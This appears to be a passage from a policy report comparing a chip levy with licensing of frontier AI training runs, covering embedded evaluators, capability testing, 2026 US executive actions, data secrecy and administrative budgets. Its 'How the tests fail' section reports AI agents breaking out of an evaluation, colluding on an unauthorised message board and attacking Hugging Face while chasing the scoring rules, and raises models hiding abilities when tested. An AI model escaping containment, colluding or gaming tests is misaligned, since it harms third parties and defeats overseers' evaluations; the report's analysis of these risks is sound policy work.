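Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In September 2026, the heads of several companies went further and promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes these evaluators as having much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns.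 More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the company or accepting payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

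GovAI wants these evaluators to start with how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended. This work doesn't require adding up FLOP, but evaluators with employee-like access would be well placed to notice a large run. A legislature could require them to report any run missing from the developer's filings. Without such a law, the evaluators depend on the company's consent, and a developer that wanted to hide a run could keep them away from it.

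## Testing models before a licence is granted

A government that wants to refuse licences to dangerous models, and not simply to large ones, has to test them. A compute threshold is only an "initial filter", as Scholefield and colleagues call it, because two developers can use the same FLOP with different data and methods and get models of very different ability. An inspector who confirmed every figure in the example buyer's file would know that the run took about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the model could break into a hospital's computers.

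A chip levy needs no such tests. Customs officers never find out what the chips are used for, and the importer of the example cluster owes the same $750 million whether it trains a harmless translation model or one that can hack at an expert level.

### Before, during or after the run

A training licence in the strict sense comes before the run, when there is no model to test. Officials could test the developer's previous model and ask how much larger the new run will be, but this would give them only a forecast of the new model's abilities. The campaign group PauseAI would include expected abilities in its treaty threshold, but it admits that they are hard to predict.

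The law could instead split the decision in two. The office would allow the run to start based on the FLOP estimate and the previous model's tests, then decide about release after evaluators had tested the new model. It could also require a test partway through, on a copy the developer saves during training. The example run passes 10^26 FLOP after about 33 days, so evaluators could test that day's copy while training continued for the remaining 57 days. A bad result would give officials grounds to stop the run, but a good one would reassure them much less because the model would keep improving, and later stages such as reinforcement learning can improve it a great deal.

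### What an evaluator does

Evaluators need the right version of a model to measure its capabilities. The public version usually refuses to help with a pathogen, so testing only that version shows how well the model refuses but little about what it can do. This matters because some users will find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers therefore often give American government evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

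The evaluators then choose tests. Scholefield and colleagues repeat a widely used list of dangerous abilities, which includes hacking, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, planning over long periods and spreading to new computers. A biology test often begins with questions about laboratory work, which are quick to mark. For hacking, evaluators can build a closed network with deliberate weaknesses and count the machines the model takes over. To test autonomous action, they can give the model a long job, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new server, and see how far it gets without help.

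The results depend heavily on how hard the evaluators try. Suppose a model breaks into a test machine on 5% of its attempts. An evaluator who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). Even 60 failures in a row wouldn't rule out a 5% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all 60 attempts in about one of every 22 such tests.

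A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. They also cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have.

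No evaluator can try everything, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a particular kind of attacker could get out of the model with a given budget and amount of time. An office might choose a criminal group with $100,000 and three months. It could then compare two models fairly, though it would have to pick the attacker before seeing the results.

Someone then has to judge what the scores mean. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that low scores are more conclusive than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that answers them all still might not be able to, because a novice also needs laboratory skills. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with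 the model than without it.

The legislature also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials must show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the treaty proposals, want developers to supply evidence that it is safe. Under Righetti's rule, a model that failed all 60 hacking attempts would probably get its licence. Under Miotti and Wasil's it might not, and it's unclear what evidence would be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a licensing office that required such a certificate would have to refuse every application or accept certificates that the evaluations can't support.

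The evaluators then send their report to an official, who could grant or refuse the licence, limit the first release to selected customers or require stronger safeguards. If the office has to give reasons, meet a deadline and face an appeal, the evaluators must keep records good enough to defend in court.

Approval can't be final, because a model can later gain abilities from new tools, further training or a better method that a customer discovers. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, but a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. The licence would need to state which changes trigger a new test. New training is the easiest trigger to define, and the law could borrow the one-third limit that the EU applies to modified models. A customer's new software is much harder to detect, because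 the office may never hear of it.

Retesting also does little good once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer then loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Officials would have to do all their testing before publication and assume that users will remove the safeguards.

### Who can test, and for how long

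The American government evaluates models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If it started with the first agreements, that is about two a month. A licensing office would probably have enough work for a team of that size, but each application would take more work because a refused applicant could sue.

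| Evaluator | How it gets a model | Time before release | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Depends on the developer | None of its own |
| US agencies under the June 2026 order | The developer offers access | Up to 30 days | None under the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer's consent | Depends on the developer | None |
| METR, Apollo Research and similar groups | The developer's invitation | Depends on the developer | None |
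| EU AI Office | Legal demand, since August 2026 | No fixed period | The Commission can have a model withdrawn |

METR is an American non-profit that measures how well models work on their own. It and the other private groups can publish an unwelcome finding if their contracts allow it, but they can't make a company wait.

Thirty days is enough to run question sets and many hacking tests. It would hardly be enough for Righetti's randomised trial, which needs volunteers, a laboratory and time for the volunteers to attempt the tasks. The developer might also keep changing the model during the month and then release a version that nobody outside the company had tested.

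Evaluators also need to be independent of people who want a particular answer. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

### The American arrangement of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began drafting an order. President Trump called off the signing in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised version on June 2 that cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, IAPP notes.

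*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, covers only hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, such as operators of critical infrastructure that need time to fix their systems. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

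Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, and restored them on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government had not carried out a formal test or agreed on a threshold beforehand, and that a jailbreak found by Amazon apparently prompted the decision. Export law was also poorly suited to the task. Harvard Law Review notes that in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

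OpenAI was more cautious after that. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. The administration cleared a general release by July 8, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Both the 12-day delay and Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal were shorter than the 30 days in the order.

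Adam Conner, who wrote that article, made the same argument for the legal site Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems right about the effect, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its main products and its consent was hardly voluntary. But the system lacks most of what makes a licence workable for an applicant, because no company can look up the standard, count on a deadline or appeal a refusal to a designated court. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that officials could use the same power to favour a friendly company without outsiders knowing.

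Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished their testing framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's institute, which can test only what developers send it. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

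There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and hackers could learn from them which abilities worried the government most. These reasons don't extend to the rest of the procedure. A driving school, for example, knows what the examiner will assess without knowing the route. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria. The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out.

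### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause and sets out five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

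Unlike the 30 days in the June order, this wait restricts what a company does internally, which a release licence would not cover. If the example run ended on day 90, its developer could not use the model to develop a successor until between day 150 and day 180. Officials would find this hard to check from outside, because no customs form or product launch marks the day a company starts using a model internally. Someone would also have to test the model to decide whether it was "much stronger" than the last. Embedded evaluators could observe when internal use begins and run the tests, which may be why the proposal includes them.

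Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A draft bill that Anthropic had already shown to members of Congress goes into more detail on testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

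Evaluators could rarely show that much. A laboratory test can establish that a model can help with an attack, but "imminent" seems to require evidence that an attack is coming. The draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. If developers also chose their evaluators, one with a reputation for harsh reports could still lose customers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already objected to Amodei's first essay on the grounds that the company winning the race was proposing how to run it.

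The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory outside tests cost a small developer a larger share of its budget, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state AI laws. But the speed limit falls first on whoever has the strongest model, which in November 2026 was arguably Anthropic, and a compute threshold would exempt most small companies. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has so far had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

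### How the tests fail

Tests go out of date quickly. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability until February 2026, when OpenAI said that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). If a licensing office set a pass mark in law, the meaning of that mark would change every few months. The office would need staff to keep writing new secret tests, and a way to compare scores from year to year. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's prompts can also significantly change how well a system does.

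A more troubling possibility is that a model behaves differently because it is being tested. It could hide an ability, or behave well until the evaluators have gone. An incident in July 2026 gave evaluators reason to worry about this. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored. An agent that looks for the scoring rules knows that it is in a test. This doesn't prove that any model has deliberately failed a test, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model can't tell when it is being tested.

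The incident also shows that testing itself can be dangerous. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. A licensing office would face a greater danger, because it would want to test models without their safeguards and would encourage them to hack as well as they could.

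The obvious remedy is to cut the test machines off from the internet. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October after its models took unintended actions on real websites. But real attackers have internet access, so a sealed test may understate what a model can do. The office could build imitation websites and company networks inside the sealed site, but they would be slow to build and need constant updating. The office would also have to guard against theft, since the site might hold unprotected copies of several companies' strongest models at once.

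## What each system costs and what data it puts in government hands

A test site that held several companies' unprotected models would be the most tempting target that either system would create. Both systems would also give the government information that companies hide from their rivals. The table lists the main records. Some already exist, some appear only in drafts, and the rest would require a new law.

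| Record | Who files it | How often | How many filers | How sensitive | What it can't tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excise return | Chip designers | Quarterly | A few dozen | High: sales and prices | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Entry summary | Importers | Every shipment | Hundreds for accelerators, many more for other computers | Moderate: prices, suppliers | How many accelerators a server holds, and what they compute |
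| Chip counts | Fabs and packagers | Quarterly | A few dozen | High: unreleased products | Where the chips went after packaging |
| End-use claim | Importers that want an exemption | Every shipment | Perhaps thousands | Moderate | Whether the buyer keeps to the stated use |
| EU notification | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Once per model | Perhaps a few dozen | Moderate: size of the run | Where the chips are, and what the model can do |
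| US training notice and answers (2024 draft) | Developers and cluster owners | Quarterly | 0 to 15 | Very high: plans, security, test results | Runs by companies that don't file |
| Customer records and computing totals | Cloud providers | Kept continuously, totals twice a year | 25 to 1,837 | High: personal data, customers' spending | What a customer computed |
| Inspection file | Operators and inspectors | Every visit | One per site | Very high: floor plans, logs | What happened at undeclared sites |
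| Evaluation report | Evaluators | Every model | A few dozen models | Very high: the model's weaknesses | What the model can do with tools that nobody tried |

The Department of Commerce (2024) published the range for cloud providers with its proposal for customer checks. The range for developers comes from the Federal Register notice of the reporting draft. The other counts are rough estimates.

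### What a leak would reveal

A thief who stole the levy file on the example cluster would learn how many servers the buyer ordered (12,500), the price of each ($300,000), who built them and when they arrived. Nvidia's rivals could use the price in their own offers, and its other customers could demand the same discount. Nvidia might lose a lot of money, but the damage would fade as prices changed. Analysts already estimate Nvidia's shipments fairly well from company accounts.

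The licence file would show when and where the buyer planned to train, and on how much data. It would also describe how the buyer guards the model's weights and which safety tests the model failed. A rival could copy the training plan. A foreign intelligence service could use the security description to plan a theft of the weights, which fit on a portable drive. The buyer couldn't undo that theft, whereas it could renegotiate a price after a leak. The test results could also harm people outside the company, because a description of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same.

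In its 2024 draft, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Yet it planned to take the quarterly notices by email, and left the method for submitting the detailed answers to later instructions. In its October 2024 reply, CCIA asked BIS to provide a safer way to file, publish its security procedures and limit how much data it would collect. Those requests seem reasonable, since in 2023 hackers whom American officials linked to China read the email of the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS.

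Collecting less data is probably the best protection against theft. The European notification contains a FLOP total and an account of how the developer estimated it, which would be of little use to a thief. A licensing office could also send officials to read security plans at the developer's premises instead of keeping copies, but this would make it harder to compare developers or check an old answer after an incident.

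The levy's records become more sensitive as the legislature adds measures against evasion. A register with the serial number and address of every accelerator would help a thief or saboteur choose which building to target. A research exemption would give the tax office logs of what each cluster ran.

Published tax statistics can reveal a company's business when few companies pay the tax. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* withholds some numbers for this reason. One table reports 200 requests for advance agreements on prices between related companies, but omits the subtotals for two of the three types of request. A reader could have found a single missing subtotal by subtraction. Similarly, if Nvidia and AMD paid nearly all of a chip levy, AMD could subtract its own payment from the published total and learn roughly what Nvidia had sold. The Treasury would therefore have to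 delay publishing the total or combine it with other taxes.

### The secrecy laws

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes American tax returns confidential, and an official who deliberately leaks one commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. That penalty may deter leaks, but it cannot make leaked records secret again. In January 2024 a judge imposed the maximum sentence on Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who had given reporters the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

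An excise on chips would have this protection because it would be an internal revenue tax, but a customs duty would not, because entry summaries fall under a different body of law. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose the business information in them, on penalty of up to a year in prison. However, reporters can obtain ships' cargo manifests from customs, and data companies sell the contents. Air cargo manifests aren't available this way, and many accelerators travel by air.

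Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which would have covered the reports in the 2024 draft, forbids officials to publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential under this section. The maximum penalty for a violation is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. An official who leaked a developer's security plans would therefore risk a shorter sentence than one who leaked its tax return, although leaking the plans could do far more damage. A licensing law should probably set the longer sentence for leaking security plans.

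CCIA also wanted the rule to state that the reports are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 705 probably exempts them already, so BIS would lose nothing by adding the sentence.

The secrecy rules in Section 6103 also limit which agencies the IRS may give return information to. Without a new exception, a tax office couldn't give a licensing office the chip counts that would help it decide which data centers to visit. Congress could add one, but each agency that received the records would be another place they could leak from.

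### What governments spend to collect a tax

Tax agencies usually measure their efficiency by what they spend to collect each $100.

| Collector | Year | Taxes covered | Cost per 100 collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Fiscal 2025 | Most federal taxes, $5.3 trillion | $0.36 |
| US alcohol and tobacco bureau (TTB) | Fiscal 2025 | Alcohol, tobacco and firearms excises, $15.4 billion | About $0.50 |
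| TTB | Fiscal 2021 | The same excises | About $0.27 |
| UK tax authority (HMRC) | 2023–24 | British taxes, without customs | Just over £0.50 |

The IRS figure makes the agency look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the figure is calculated from gross collections, before refunds, and because employers do much of the work by withholding tax from wages.

The Treasury's Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) is a closer model for a chip excise, because it taxes the makers of particular goods. According to TTB's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, it collected $199 for every dollar spent on collection in fiscal 2025, down from $375 four years earlier. Tobacco revenue fell while TTB spent more on field enforcement and computer systems. The cost of collecting $100 therefore depends on the size of the tax base as well as the collector's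 efficiency. A chip tax that reduced chip sales would look less efficient as its revenue fell.

TTB collects an average of about $350,000 from each of its nearly 44,000 taxpayers. The designer of the example cluster's chips would owe $750 million on one order. A chip levy should therefore cost much less to administer per $100 collected than TTB's excises, unless disputes over prices or exemptions take up a lot of auditors' time.

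TTB's large taxpayers, those that owe more than $50,000 a year, made 99.5% of their payments on time in fiscal 2025 but filed only 93% of their tax returns and 90% of their operational reports on time. Late reports would matter more for a chip levy than they do for beer, because auditors would need the chip counts from every stage to notice a missing shipment.

The alcohol tax also shows that two agencies can collect one excise. TTB's *Tax Collections* (2026) lists the same standard rate, $13.50 per proof gallon, for domestic and imported spirits. Receipts in fiscal 2025 were $4.3 billion on domestic spirits and $2.5 billion on imported ones, and the import data come from customs. A charge per TPP point could work the same way, with the tax office collecting from American designers and customs from everyone else.

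Customs has no equally clear cost figure because the same officers check travellers, drugs and cargo. In Britain, HMRC's cost of collection does not include customs work, according to the National Audit Office (NAO).

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) publishes its audit results. In fiscal 2025 it completed 465 audits and collected $235.5 million from them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. The government raised $195 billion in customs duties that year, according to a Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget figure cited in Fox News' *CBP announces record-breaking $200 billion tariff revenue amid Trump administration enforcement push*. The audits therefore brought in about $506,000 each, but only 12 cents for every $100 of duty. CBP relies almost entirely on what importers declare. Auditing 300 chip importers every year would increase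 its number of audits by nearly two-thirds.

### What importers spend

Importers pay a merchandise processing fee on shipments worth $2,500 or more, according to CBO's *Customs User Fees* (2026). The fee is capped at about $650 per shipment, so the example buyer would pay about $81,000 on its 125 shipments of servers. If each entry also took brokers and staff ten hours at $150 an hour, the buyer would spend another $187,500. Together, these costs are less than 0.03% of the $937.5 million in duty.

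That ratio is low because each shipment is so valuable. For most taxes, compliance costs are a much larger burden. NAO's *The administrative cost of the tax system* (2025) reports an estimate that complying with value-added tax costs registered businesses £5.4 billion a year. Based on the NAO's percentages, HMRC spent about £4.3 billion collecting every tax except customs. Businesses therefore spend more to comply with one tax than the government spends to collect nearly all of them, and the cost per £100 leaves out what businesses spend.

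A chip duty that covers broad tariff numbers could also create paperwork for importers of ordinary computers, even when they owe nothing.

### What developers would spend on reports

BIS estimated that the 2024 draft reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. CCIA calculated that this came to 333 hours each for the maximum of 15 companies and replied that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no estimate of its own. It asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and to allow 60 days for answers instead of 30.

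CCIA is probably right about the hours. An average of 333 hours a year is about 83 a quarter, or two weeks of one employee's time. In that time, the employee would have to collect training plans from engineers, security descriptions from another team and red-team results from a third, and then get lawyers to approve the answers.

The correction barely changes the comparison between the two systems. At $150 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $750,000. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the whole industry would spend $7.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the price of the example cluster. Companies with that much computing have more reason to object to the secrecy risk than to the paperwork.

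### What cloud providers would spend on customer checks

The estimated cost to cloud providers runs from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Department of Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It counted 25 core providers for the lower figure and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the upper one, though it expected the rule not to affect most of the resellers.

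The upper estimate for the identity checks alone is $71.5 million, based on 1,837 companies each checking 1,000 new accounts a year at about $39 per check, the cost of 20 minutes of a manager's time. Updating the identification programmes costs nearly as much.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, disputed almost every input to these cost estimates. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The upper estimate for identity checks would rise from $71.5 million to about $920 million if each check cost $500.

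Bank reviews are an imperfect comparison because the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and because banks investigate where a customer's money comes from as well as who the customer is. Still, 20 minutes seems too short for a company with several layers of owners. The department used the same 20-minute figure for a report on a foreign customer's training run, which would have had to describe the customer's security practices and estimate the number of operations.

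A training licence would need far fewer checks. If the law covered only customers with thousands of accelerators, there might be 500 of them. Even at $4,500 per check, the highest figure in the bank survey, checking them all would cost $2.25 million a year. The total cost therefore depends much more on how many customers the law covers than on the price of a check.

The government's own share of the cost was small, though the notice miscalculates it. The Department of Commerce put it at $409,200 a year, for two officials who would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000, and the printed total would be correct if each official spent four hours per notification.

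### The offices that would do the work

The budgets and staff of existing offices give a rough idea of what a licensing system would need. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to run all its export controls, including those on chips. For the same year, it allowed up to $10 million for the U.S. government's model evaluation office, then called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute has had roughly £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and other policies rather than supervising models.

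These offices can't simply take on new work. The British institute has the most money for testing but no legal power over developers. BIS has legal powers but few people who can evaluate a model.

TTB's permit office is a useful guide to the routine part of licensing. In fiscal 2025 it received nearly 7,200 applications from companies that wanted to make or sell alcohol, tobacco or firearms. Approval took 50 days on average, and 63% of applications for new permits arrived incomplete or with errors. An application to open a brewery is much simpler than one to train a frontier model, so a licensing office that promised decisions within 30 days would run a considerable risk of missing its deadline.

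A levy would also need new staff while staffing at the IRS and TTB is falling. The IRS had 99,628 employees in September 2024 and 80,967 a year later, and TTB's budget reduces its collection staff from 248 to 205.

### Two illustrative budgets

The two budgets below cover an ordinary year, after the government has set up each system. All the inputs are assumptions except the cost of an official. CT Strategies' *The Trade Perspective* reports a request for $122.9 million to hire 450 customs officers, or about $273,000 each.

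The levy is uniform, at $7,500 on each of two million accelerators a year. It raises $15 billion, about as much as TTB collects.

| Uniform levy | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and customs officials | 60 at $273,000 | $16.4 million |
| Computer systems and chip register | | $8.0 million |
| Laboratory tests and outside lawyers | | $3.0 million |
| **Government total** | | **$27.4 million** |
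| Companies' returns and chip counts | 300 companies, 500 hours each at $150 | $22.5 million |
| Customs entries | 2,500 shipments, 10 hours each at $150 | $3.8 million |
| **Company total** | | **$26.3 million** |

The licensing office reviews, inspects and tests 30 training runs a year.

| Training licence | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff for customer reports, legal work and management | 60 at $273,000 | $16.4 million |
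| Secure test site | | $20.0 million |
| Computer systems and security | | $15.0 million |
| Application reviews | Two officials for six months per run | $8.2 million |
| Inspections | Five inspectors for six weeks per run | $4.9 million |
| Evaluations | Ten evaluators for two months per run, at $450,000 a year each | $22.5 million |
| Computing for tests | $300,000 per run | $9.0 million |
| **Government total** | | **$96.0 million** |
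| Developers' applications | 5,000 hours per run at $150 | $22.5 million |
| Cloud providers' checks | 25 providers at $1 million | $25.0 million |
| **Company total** | | **$47.5 million** |

On these assumptions, the licensing office costs the government 3.5 times as much as the levy. This ranking is fairly robust. Even if the levy needed 248 officials, the number TTB employed to collect taxes from 44,000 taxpayers, it would cost about $79 million, still less than the licensing office.

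However, the levy is not cheaper than every alternative. Without the evaluations and the test site, the licensing office would cost about $44 million. A reporting requirement alone, like the 2024 draft, would probably cost less than the levy for both the government and companies, because a few officials could read the notices from 15 companies.

The number of runs matters most for the licensing budget. It depends on the compute threshold and on how quickly computing gets cheaper.

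| Licensed runs a year | Government cost | Cost per run | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $66 million | $6.6 million | 17 |
| 30 | $96 million | $3.2 million | 50 |
| 300 | $497 million | $1.7 million | 500 |

At 300 runs, the office would run out of evaluators before it ran out of money. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than the salary that the assumed $450,000 would cover after overheads. A government that lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP could not test most of the models above it.

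### The cost of waiting

The licensing budget leaves out the cost to buyers of waiting for a licence, which may be the largest cost. The example buyer's chips cost $3 billion, or about $2.1 million a day over four years. If the whole cluster stood idle for 30 days, the buyer would lose about $62 million worth of use, almost 20 times what the government spends on the run.

The real loss would usually be smaller, because the buyer could run experiments or serve customers in the meantime. Even so, doubling the number of reviewers, inspectors and evaluators would cost about $1.2 million per run, and would pay for itself if it shortened the wait of an otherwise idle cluster by a single day. Cutting the office's budget to make licensing look cheap would probably raise its overall cost.

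A levy causes no comparable delay. The importer pays estimated duty after customs has released the goods, and any dispute about the amount can continue while the chips are in use.

### How exemptions change the result

The levy costs little to administer only if it is uniform. Suppose each exemption brings 1,000 claims a year, and officials spend 30 hours on the paperwork for each claim and 150 hours visiting each of the one in ten claimants they inspect. If an official works 1,800 hours a year, each exemption requires 25 more officials and costs $6.8 million a year.

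Such a visit might confirm that a company is a startup, but officials would have to check the cluster's logs to verify a research claim. If each visit took 30 weeks of staff time, the same as a licensing inspection, an exemption would cost $20.9 million a year.

| Levy | Government cost | Revenue | Cost per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $27 million | $15 billion | $0.18 |
| Uniform, but companies buy half as many chips | $27 million | $7.5 billion | $0.37 |
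| Seven exemptions covering half the chips, short visits | $75 million | $7.5 billion | $1.00 |
| Seven exemptions covering half the chips, thorough visits | $174 million | $7.5 billion | $2.32 |
| Seven exemptions covering 95% of the chips, short visits | $75 million | $750 million | $10.03 |

A levy with four exemptions already costs more to run than the licensing office if visits are thorough. The estimate treats all exemptions alike, although some claims are much easier to check than others. The last row is the closest to the January 2026 duty, which has raised very little from the main flow of AI hardware.

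TTB's experience suggests that the assumed number of claims could be too low. Congress extended reduced tax rates to alcohol importers, who must pay the full rate and claim the difference back from TTB. In fiscal 2025 TTB received about 11,000 of these claims, more than double its initial projections, and paid out over $304 million. It could validate 68% of the eligible claims automatically by comparing them with data from other sources. No outside database records whether an accelerator is used for research, so a chip levy's exemptions would need more manual work.

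Some claims would also be false. Texas Border Business reports that CBP's list of tariff evasion schemes includes "double dipping", in which an importer claims more than one exemption to avoid duty. Pursuing small evaders is expensive. According to TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?*, HMRC estimates that it spends about 7 pence for each additional pound it recovers or protects from small businesses, more than ten times its average cost per pound.

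A government could skip visits and accept every signed statement. That would keep the levy cheap to run, but anyone willing to sign could claim an exemption. The January duty seems close to this, since CBP has published no procedure for checking claims.

### The parallel with carbon taxes

Governments face a similar choice with carbon emissions. They can tax carbon where fuel enters the economy, at mines, refineries and ports, or they can make factories and power stations measure and report their emissions. The economist Gilbert Metcalf and the law professor David Weisbach calculated in 2009 that the United States could cover about 80% of its emissions by taxing fewer than 3,000 companies. The European Union's emissions trading system requires thousands of individual sites to monitor their emissions and pay independent verifiers to check their reports.

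Sweden has used both a carbon tax and an emissions trading system, sometimes on the same companies. In a 2019 study, the economists Jessica Coria and Jūratė Jaraitė surveyed Swedish firms and found that monitoring, reporting and verification cost less under the tax than under the trading system. This supports the expectation that a chip levy would be cheaper to run than a system that tracks computing inside data centers.

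A tax on AI chips can't stand in for checks on training runs, because an accelerator doesn't determine what its owner will compute. This is the one point where the comparison with a coal tax fails, and it matters most for licensing. The carbon in a tonne of coal determines almost exactly how much carbon dioxide it releases when burned, so a tax on coal is very nearly a tax on emissions, and the government loses little by not visiting the power station.

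Exemptions also complicate carbon taxes. A tax on coal charges a power station for its carbon dioxide even if the station captures and buries it. To refund the tax, officials need measurements from the site, which taxing fuel was supposed to make unnecessary. A research exemption from the chip levy would likewise require officials to collect information on how the chips are used.

The $27 million and $96 million budgets pay for different things. The levy's budget covers collecting $15 billion and raising the price of computing for everyone, while the licensing budget gives the government advance knowledge of 30 training runs and the power to stop a run.

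### Who could pay for the licensing office

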